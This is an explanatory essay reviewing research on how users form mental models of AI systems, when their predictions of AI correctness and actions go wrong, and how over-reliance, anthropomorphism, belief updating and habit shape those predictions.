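# How users predict what AI systems will do, and when wrong predictions cause harm

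## What it is to predict an AI system, and when a wrong prediction is dangerous

People who use an AI system have to predict what it will do. They use their expectations to decide what to hand over, what to check and when to step in, whether they are reading a chatbot's answer, sitting in a car that steers itself or giving a program access to a mailbox. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied these expectations since the 1980s, first for ordinary devices and software and now for systems that learn from data.

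*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an invented but realistic case in which a doctor decides which patients should join a support program after they leave hospital. The program is expensive and makes a return to hospital less likely, so she wants to give its places to the patients who would otherwise come back. An AI system predicts whether each patient will return, and 95 percent of its predictions are correct. After a year of using the system, she has learned from experience that she can trust it on elderly patients. But this holds only for the version she has been using, and may no longer be true after an update.

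She can learn little about the patient in front of her from the 95 percent figure. She needs to know which patients make up the other 5 percent.

### Mental models and error boundaries

The doctor's idea of the system is a mental model, a user's working picture of what a system can do, where it fails and how it will act. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often use it interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory", and that they study mental models with methods, from free drawing to prediction tests, that assume different things about what a mental model is.

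The error boundary is a property of the system, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents the error boundary and the user's mental model as functions. For an input x on which the system recommends h(x), the error boundary f(x, h(x)) is true if the recommendation is right. The mental model m(x′) is true if the user trusts the system on that case. Where m and f disagree, the user either trusts a wrong recommendation or distrusts a right one.

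The mark on x′ indicates that the doctor and the system have different information about the same patient. She may know that a man does not take his tablets, which his electronic record omits, while the system may have newer test results than she has seen. Two patients who look alike to her can therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary, in which case no amount of experience will teach her exactly where it runs.

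How well people learn a boundary also depends on its shape. In a game that Bansal and colleagues built, online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or pay to have the right answer computed, and they could score only by learning where Marvin went wrong. One worker, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that color didn't matter. Workers scored lower when the rule behind the errors had two parts joined by "or". When Marvin mostly failed where the rule applied but sometimes failed elsewhere too, about half the workers chose well, with very little improvement over time. These results probably overstate how well people learn, since the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter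 of workers to exclude careless ones.

### What a user predicts

The two functions deal only with whether an answer will be correct. The doctor needs to predict this, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose.

An AI agent takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages, so the user also has to predict what actions it will take. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out of the shared record. Programmers often list files containing passwords there. If the agent can read those files, the programmer may send secrets to the company that runs the model. Knowing the agent's error boundary for programming would not have helped, because the code it writes may be flawless.

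Users also predict whether the system will stop or ask. A user who tells an agent to tidy a folder and goes to lunch may be counting on it to ask before it deletes anything. People use this prediction to decide whether to watch the system at all, so if it is wrong, nobody is there to notice if their other predictions are wrong too.

There is no obvious reason for skill at one of these predictions to carry over to the others. In her year of experience, the doctor has learned a good deal about the system's correctness but nothing about what it would do if someone let it book the program places itself.

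### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

The doctor can predict the system without being able to explain it. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) calls this kind of mental model functional, or shallow, because the user knows how to use the system. A structural, or deep, model also includes how and why the system works. In the paper's example, knowing how to use a computer doesn't help someone fix one that won't power on. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, makes a slightly different distinction, between how a system behaves and how it works internally. The review also found that these two categories leave out much of what people believe, since many users reason about AI systems by analogy or as if the systems were human.

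Structural knowledge seems likely to improve predictions, especially in situations new to the user. Kulesza and colleagues found some evidence of a benefit. They gave 62 people a music recommender to adjust over five days and taught half of them how the recommender chose songs. The participants whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

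In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants each watched one of two videos about a writing assistant, then used it to write a cover letter. One video explained how to use the assistant, and a longer one also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. People who saw the longer video scored better on questions about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more flawed suggestions per word and their letters contained more errors. Their letters were no worse in relevance, flow or tone.

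I would treat this result cautiously. The experiment had only 48 participants, the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight participants had pointed the other way, with the better-informed group accepting half the proportion of flawed suggestions that the other group did. The experimenters had also planted the mistakes, so knowing how a language model picks its next words could not have helped anyone find them. Still, the planted mistakes illustrate a distinction that Bansal and colleagues draw between knowing how a system works and knowing when it errs. Learning how a system works can make users more confident without helping them predict its errors.

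### Why language models are harder to predict

Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of a design guidebook, begins by noting that a hammer you buy today will be the same hammer tomorrow. Most ordinary software is similar enough that a user can try something, see what happens and expect the same result next time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most agents, make that expectation unreliable in several ways.

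Hoefer (2025) points out in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that people build mental models by repeating an interaction and noticing the pattern, while a language model may respond differently to nearly the same request. Errors that come and go on similar inputs blur the boundary between what the system gets right and what it gets wrong, and workers in the assembly-line game hardly learned boundaries of that kind.

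Their abilities are also uneven by human standards. Google PAIR gives the example of a photo tool that finds every picture of a friend except some that show her from behind. People who can recognize a friend's face can usually recognize her from behind too, so the user has no reason to expect the tool to miss those pictures. Language models handle a far wider range of tasks, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this breadth can make them seem competent at everything, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields.

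Human-like language makes the gaps harder to see. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how models produce invented content in the same fluent and often confident wording as true content, so users mistake fluency for reliability. A fluent mistranslation, for example, has no surface signs of error. Yet *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that users got better with practice at predicting where a speech translation system was wrong, mainly by using such signs.

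Finally, the system changes. A company can replace the language model inside a product without changing how the product looks. Even between changes, users may not know which system they are forming expectations about. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that the lines between the original model, the version a company has adapted and the application around it are blurred. One chatbot may refuse a request that another built on the same model will answer, so a user who draws a conclusion about "the AI" from either one will be wrong about the other.

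### How likely to be right is likely enough

No user predicts an AI system perfectly, so users sometimes rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or not using a system's output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both terms in nearly these words. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that the terms describe what people do, not how they feel. For example, a programmer who distrusts a coding assistant but accepts its insecure code anyway, because it is late, has over-relied on it.

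Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance or under-reliance on AI deserves more attention. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues for focusing on over-reliance, because a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance gets less study and can do as much harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people in question-answering teams missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and that the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they were initially right. These percentages are shares of different totals, and neither measures the harm an error caused.

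The cost is what decides the matter, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose that accepting a correct output brings a gain G, that accepting a wrong one brings a loss L, and that rejecting the output brings nothing either way. If the output is correct with probability p, the expected value of accepting it unchecked is

pG − (1 − p)L.

Accepting pays when this is at least zero, which rearranges to

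p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. With G = 1 and L = 9, it is 9/10, so the user should accept without checking only if the output is at least 90 percent likely to be correct. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold drops to one half. In the assembly-line game, a correct acceptance earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16, so the threshold was 80 percent. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time in the version of the game that Bansal and colleagues used to study updates, so workers who accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

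The threshold applies to each case, so it is useful to know where the error boundary lies. Suppose the doctor gains 1 when she accepts a correct prediction and loses 9 when she accepts a wrong one, and that the system's 95 percent accuracy breaks down into 80 percent for a fifth of her patients and 98.75 percent for the rest. The average is above her threshold of 90 percent, and if she accepts every prediction she gains 0.5 per patient on average. If she knows which fifth to leave out, her average gain across all patients rises to 0.7 with the same system.

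But rejecting an output rarely has a value of exactly zero. If its value is V, the threshold becomes (L + V) / (G + L). *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who can either accept a recommendation or solve the task personally, which takes effort. If the doctor would always be right on her own and the effort subtracts half a unit, V is 0.5 and she should accept only outputs that are at least 95 percent likely to be correct. If the alternative is poor, as in a clinic with no specialist, V might be −2, and 70 percent is enough. So the health workers' case for worrying about over-reliance depends on their having a decent alternative to the AI.

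Less over-reliance is weak evidence that a user predicts the system better. A user can follow this rule perfectly and still over-rely. If they accept outputs that each have a 95 percent chance of being correct, about one in twenty will be wrong, and accepting those counts as over-reliance even though the decisions were sound. A user who rejects every output never over-relies, but may have no idea where the system fails.

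### When a wrong prediction is dangerous

Most wrong predictions cause no harm. A wrong prediction causes serious harm only if the user acts on it, nobody catches the result in time, and the damage is large or cannot be undone.

The case of the programmer with the .gitignore file can meet all four conditions. The belief is false, the programmer opens the folder to the agent because of it, and the files may be on another company's servers before anyone checks. The severity depends on what the files contained, because a leaked password can be changed but a leaked medical record can't be made private again.

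The doctor's main difficulty is noticing the result of a wrong prediction. If she follows one and leaves a patient out of the program, she may find out only when the patient is back in hospital. If she enrolls someone who never needed it, she may never find out, because a patient who stays well looks like a success for the program. The conditions also cover under-reliance, since a doctor who overrides a correct warning is acting on a wrong prediction too, and her skepticism does not help the patient.

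Predicting what an AI system will do matters much less when its output is easy to verify. Suppose a check takes effort c and always reveals any error. A user who checks everything keeps every correct output and discards every wrong one, just as a user with perfect foresight would, but spends an extra c per output. A better mental model of the system can therefore save the user at most c per output. A user who can check by clicking a link doesn't need to predict when the system will fail, but when checking means redoing the work, c is large and the user has to rely mostly on prediction.

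This assumes that someone checks. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers whose court brief cited six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up a case is one of the easiest tasks in legal work, but the lawyers had predicted that they did not need to. With agents, timing also matters, because checking that an agent chose the right folder to delete is no use after the deletion unless there is a backup.

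## Where users' expectations come from

Users' expectations of an AI system usually start with what other people say about it. Users fill in what they don't know by comparing the system with people or with software they already know, adjust their view over the first few exchanges, and then settle into habits.

Much of the research on users' expectations relies on questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a system or how intelligent it seems. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues found in *On a Scale of 1 to 5* that there are too few validated questionnaires for this purpose and that researchers tend to adapt old ones or write their own. Stated trust is also a poor substitute for behavior. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) warns that people who report more trust in an AI don't necessarily rely on it more. A stated prediction, such as "the next answer has a 70 percent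 chance of being right", is also a self-report, but researchers can check it against what the system does.

### Descriptions and reputation

People have expectations of AI help before they know which system they will get. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task, and they preferred AI assistance to getting help from another participant described as highly intelligent. The expected savings were wrong for all four kinds of task when compared with the times people actually took.

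Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested what happens when a model's description is wrong. They gave each of 162 online workers one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page describing the model they were about to use. Another third, the oversold group, saw a page for a stronger model from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read about GPT-5. The rest, the undersold group, saw a page for a weaker model from the same family. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

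Before the tasks, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less, at 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. These gaps narrowed after people used the models but did not close. The descriptions affected people who often used chatbots no less than people who rarely did.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work, which GPT-5 graded. The grades rose with the model's actual strength but did not predict how participants' opinions changed. Participants thought better of a model after the session if they felt it had met or exceeded their expectations, or if they had become more confident in working with it.

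Both findings about opinions rest on self-reports, and the second has two other weaknesses. People's reports that a model exceeded their expectations partly measure the same thing as their ratings of it. The grades were also noisy. GPT-5's grades correlated weakly with those of human graders (about 0.3), and the humans agreed with one another no better. That much noise could hide a real link between results and opinions.

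In the chat logs from the acronym task, participants whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages and submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording. Those whose model was undersold wrote longer messages and worked with it more collaboratively. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions, but the groups also used different models. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group were using the strongest. Some of the short, repeated requests may have been a reaction to bad acronyms.

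In these tasks, the model produced work of much the same quality whatever the participant thought of it, but this doesn't show that overselling is harmless. A doctor who has to accept or reject a recommendation is in a different position, because her opinion of the system affects what happens to the patient. Morabito and colleagues also draw this distinction.

Even an arbitrary number can set an expectation. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people used a fictitious dating site that said it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. Some got five, while others got two or ten. Participants who got five said they trusted the site without an explanation. Those who got two needed a detailed explanation, and those who got ten also wanted one.

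### Comparisons with people and with older software

A description of a system leaves most questions about it open, and many users answer those questions by treating the system as something like a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

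Users may predict what an AI system will do from what people would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices in a series of decision problems and predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choices. This is stronger evidence than a rating because the researchers could check the predictions against what the model chose. Newer models might choose differently, so the error may be larger or smaller for them.

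People's beliefs about a system's motives are also related to how they judge its abilities. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, all participants talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers told some that it had caring motives, others that its motives were manipulative, and the rest that it had none. Participants who believed it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job. This comparison groups participants by what they came to believe rather than what they were told, so the difference may partly reflect who was already inclined to like the chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) likewise found that how researchers present a model changes what sort of mind people think it has.

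There is only weak evidence that people find a more human-like chatbot more accurate. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. Participants rated the most human-like version of a chatbot as more human-like than the plainest version, but no better at the things that matter for getting facts right. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* rated their chatbot's answers 5.2 out of 7 for warmth on average, while their trust in AI chatbots in general averaged only 3.4. Perhaps people compare a chatbot to a person mainly to predict what it will choose or intend, and judge its facts on other grounds, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

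Treating a system as a person can also keep users from correcting a wrong belief about it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) draws on research that found users forgive errors more readily when they see the system as a social actor capable of "missteps". A user who forgives an error may not treat it as evidence that the system is unreliable.

Older software is the other common source of analogies. The programmer who expected a coding agent to skip the files listed in .gitignore may have been reasoning from Git, which does skip them. Older programs also show users their options. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, point out that people learn a graphical program from its menus and from actions they can undo, whereas a chatbot shows them little more than an empty box. A user can type anything into the box and will probably get a plausible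 reply, so it doesn't indicate what the system can't do.

### The first exchanges

People tend to trust a chatbot more once they have used it. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reported more trust in automation after talking to a chatbot than before the study. The researchers attribute the increase partly to the chatbot's competence and partly to its human-like manner.

People can come to trust a chatbot more even while looking for its faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants held 551 conversations, mostly about things that mattered in their daily lives, and flagged any problems they noticed. They often failed to find the faults they had expected. On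 average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

Users who look for a fault in a system and don't find it can reasonably trust the system more, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chatbot has a certain bias. Finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 9 percent if her questions would expose the bias nine times out of ten, but only to about 44 percent if they would expose it one time in five. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated their session as a personal audit. They looked for obvious problems, such as political favoritism or help with crimes, and their questions were poorly suited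 to exposing subtler biases.

Even participants who found problems with the chatbot came away trusting it more. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that participants judged the chatbot by how useful it was and assumed its answers were deliberate and reasoned, when they are partly a matter of chance. Participants were also reassured by surface features such as a professional tone, quick replies and source citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that citations raised stated trust even when they were random.

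The rise in trust was self-reported, while the flags and conversations record what participants did. Some of the faults they failed to find may not have existed. It is also hard to say how much the probing contributed to the rise in trust, because participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* became more trusting without looking for problems. A company that lets its staff "try to break" a chatbot for an afternoon may still end up with staff who trust it more but know little more about where it fails.

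### Beliefs carried from one task to another

Most people use a chatbot for more than one kind of task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studies how users' beliefs about a system change when it is good at one task and bad at another. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant's prewritten answers were right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. The researchers chose these figures to be easy to tell apart, so they are little evidence of what current models can do.

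Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right in the next round.

Participants' beliefs about one task affected their expectations of the next. When someone's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. If one participant finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 80 percent of the time and another finished it thinking 40 percent, their first estimates for travel planning would differ by roughly 12 to 17 points, before either had seen the AI plan anything. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

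Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because success at one task is usually some evidence that a system's makers are competent and that it will do well at another. The mistake is to carry over too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing contrary evidence. The doctor who has learned to trust her system's predictions about elderly patients might therefore expect too much of it if the hospital gave it a new job.

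Participants also acted on their beliefs. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, the odds that they would let it answer were 17 to 20 percent higher. People who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often, even when they thought equally well of it. Unlike studies that collect only trust ratings, the experiment links self-reported beliefs to behavior.

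### Beliefs that do not move

The same experiment measured how fast people learn. The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a participant starts out believing that the AI is right with probability b, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on n earlier answers. After t more answers, s of them right, the new belief should be

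(nb + s) / (n + t).

With b = 0.8 and n = 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 8/11, or about 73 percent. The researchers worked out each person's n by asking, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. On average, participants then changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would mean going from 80 percent to about 76.

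*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same three researchers, shows that the average of one half comes from mixing many reports that did not change at all with a smaller number that changed a good deal, rather than from people always learning at half speed. After 67.3 percent of the rounds, participants gave exactly the same estimate as before. When they did change it, the changes were on average about 95 percent of what Bayes' rule required. That figure overstates how well they updated, because it leaves out every round in which they should have changed their estimate and didn't.

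A flat line best described the estimates of 42 of the 240 participants in all three tasks, and those of 125 participants in none of them. None of the traits the researchers tested, including knowledge of AI, general trust in automation and confidence, predicted flat estimates.

For the people who never changed an estimate, the AI's answers differed from expectations by as much as they did for everyone else. These people's estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

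An unchanged estimate doesn't prove an unchanged belief, and Biswas and colleagues are careful not to treat it as proof. After moving a slider twenty times, someone may not bother to move it again for a 2-point difference, and others may round to the nearest ten. For anyone deploying a system, users' decisions about which tasks to hand over matter more than their estimates. But the study did not model beliefs and decisions together, so it remains unclear whether people with flat estimates kept handing over the same tasks regardless of the results.

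### Habit

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students in the United Kingdom and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. Frequent use may build trust, but people who trust a chatbot also have more reason to use it, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. The link with understanding is also uncertain, because in the experiment with three tasks, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI knowledge expected slightly more of the AI.

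Researchers can see habits form in chat logs without asking users to describe them. Zhu and colleagues analyzed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it. In "Please write a Python program", for instance, writing the program is the task and "please" is part of the phrasing.

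Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new ways to ask. By about the fifth conversation, the average regular user had settled on two to four types of phrasing. Curves Zhu and colleagues fitted to their data imply that after 20 conversations, such a user would have tried about 14 types of task and between three and four types of phrasing. Different users settled on different phrasings and showed no sign of converging on a best one as they gained experience.

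Users also tended to keep their early wording. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of their later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Other characteristic words and phrases were about 6 to 49 times as common later among people who had used them early. The researchers call this priming, meaning that early use makes later use more likely, and they tried to adjust statistically for differences between users. But their method can't fully rule out that an existing habit, such as politeness, explains both the early and later use, and they acknowledge that the logs can't establish causes.

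Users' habits could weaken when the system visibly changed. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the phrasing of their first requests to the new model differed more from their recent requests than those recent requests had differed from one another. These users had chosen to try the new model, so they knew the system had changed.

The logs record only what people typed, so they are indirect evidence of what people expected. Still, a user who always asks in the same few ways sees only how the system responds to those. Zhu and colleagues suggest that chatbots make this worse by giving a passable answer to almost any request. A user who gets a mediocre answer to a vague request may assume the system can't do better, and never find out that a clearer request would have got a better answer.

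## How users judge untried tasks from the answers they have seen

Users can't try an AI system on every task, so they see how it handles a few requests and guess how it would handle the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

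### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues estimated this function with an online survey. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly (the prior belief). The respondent then saw how the model had answered a different question and re-estimated the chance for the first one (the posterior belief). The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects including law, chemistry and tracking soccer players who swap positions.

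In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, the two estimates were usually the same. To find more cases in which people changed their minds, the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's questions from those pairs. The resulting 18,972 examples include a higher share of changed beliefs than random pairs would.

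People's reactions were similar enough for BERT to predict them. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked the two correctly 81 percent of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the observed answer was right reached 60 percent.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because if someone already expects a model to be right, Bayes' rule requires a bigger change after a wrong answer than after a right one, and people may not report small changes.

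How hard the questions seemed also mattered. BERT predicted that people would hardly change their expectations for a complex chemistry question after seeing a right answer to a simple question about color, but would be more likely to change them after a wrong answer. One respondent who changed their estimate explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

### How a better model can do worse in use

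Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is question x's share of the set, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's score is the sum of p(x)t(x). Vafa and colleagues call p(x) a fixed deployment distribution. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and they choose differently for different models. Question x's share then depends on the model f and is written h(x|f), so performance in use is the sum of h(x|f)t(x).

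Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions. She works out that A is good only for arithmetic, but after seeing B solve a problem in multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all of her math. The counts below are invented.

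| Questions | Number | A can answer | B can answer | User gives A | User gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Single-variable calculus | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Multivariable calculus | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 100 |

B scores 70 on the fixed set and A scores 50. In use, all of A's answers are right but only 70 percent of B's are, even though B can answer every question that A can.

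Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm each error does. B gives her 20 more right answers than A, but also 30 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −L, then A is worth 50 to her and B is worth 70 − 30L, so B is the worse choice if L is greater than two thirds. If L is 9, B is worth −200. She could have avoided this loss by giving B only arithmetic, and if she had known exactly where B fails, she would have gained 20 by switching to it.

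The same reversal can occur with any two models where the stronger one correctly answers every question the weaker one does, provided the weaker one gets something right and the stronger one gets something wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove this by imagining a user who gives the weaker model only a question it can answer and the stronger model only a question it can't. Real users are unlikely to choose so badly, so the proof doesn't show how often the reversal happens.

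### Why GPT-4 scored both best and worst

To find out how well people's expectations fit real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on what they call weighted accuracy. Let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the person's belief that it will be right. The score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Someone who gives an answer a 70 percent chance of being right scores 0.7 if it is right and 0.3α if it is wrong, where α is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The researchers average these scores over many pairs of questions and divide by the highest possible average, so the result lies between 0 and 1. An answer is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99.

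At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, scored lowest, at 0.466. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90 percent. At 99 percent the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people were estimated to give it a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on questions it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. A capable model gives many right answers, which raise people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong.

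The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. All eight scores at 99 percent lie within 0.013 of each other, and they come from 500 sampled pairs. The measure can also give a better model a lower score when people's expectations are accurate. Suppose people know that one model is right 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent, but can't tell which questions either model will get wrong. If they give the first model a 70 percent chance of being right on every question and the second a 40 percent chance, their beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but at the 99 percent threshold the better model scores about 0.31 and the worse one about 0.60.

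The score also doesn't reflect what users would do, because someone who needs to be 99 percent sure of a correct answer and is only 60 percent sure wouldn't give the model the question. The result is good evidence that people couldn't predict which questions GPT-4 would get wrong, but it doesn't show that cautious users would have done worse with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

The beliefs behind these scores are also estimates. BERT predicted whether seeing an answer would change a person's belief, and the researchers filled in typical updated beliefs for right and wrong answers. Respondents judged from one answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, whereas real users see many answers and know a product's reputation. The function also averages over people who may generalize quite differently.

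A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by using people's actual beliefs about 585 pairs of questions in chemistry and logic. Some answers came from language models and others from people, and respondents didn't know which were which. Their expectations matched the results better when the answers came from people. Since respondents couldn't treat the two sources differently, the gap suggests that one right answer is a better guide to the next answer when it comes from a person than when it comes from a model.

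### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

If a student solves a hard problem, a teacher can expect her to solve the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, and call this human projection. They gave 414 school math problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though the effect was about half as strong as for participants who predicted a person's results. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

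Experience corrected this only partly. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78 percent of the time on easy ones and 23 percent on hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. But at the end, 34 percent of those who worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers chose it for everything, compared with 15 percent of those who saw the AI presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

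Projection can also put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Some of the mistakes were understandable and others were strange, but parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49 percent of participants who had seen understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones.

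How hard people find a question is still some guide to whether a model will fail on it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. For almost every combination of model and task, accuracy fell as the questions became harder for people. This seems to conflict with the school math result, but Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, including sums with numbers of up to 100 digits. Human difficulty may help users predict that a model will do better on trivial questions than on very hard ones, but help little with questions in between.

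However, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty low enough for the models to avoid mistakes entirely. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. It was almost perfect up to medium difficulty only on science questions. When early models failed, they often gave no usable answer, which warned the user, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the outputs often marked wrong answers as right, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. The study left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, so we can't infer current systems' error rates from it.

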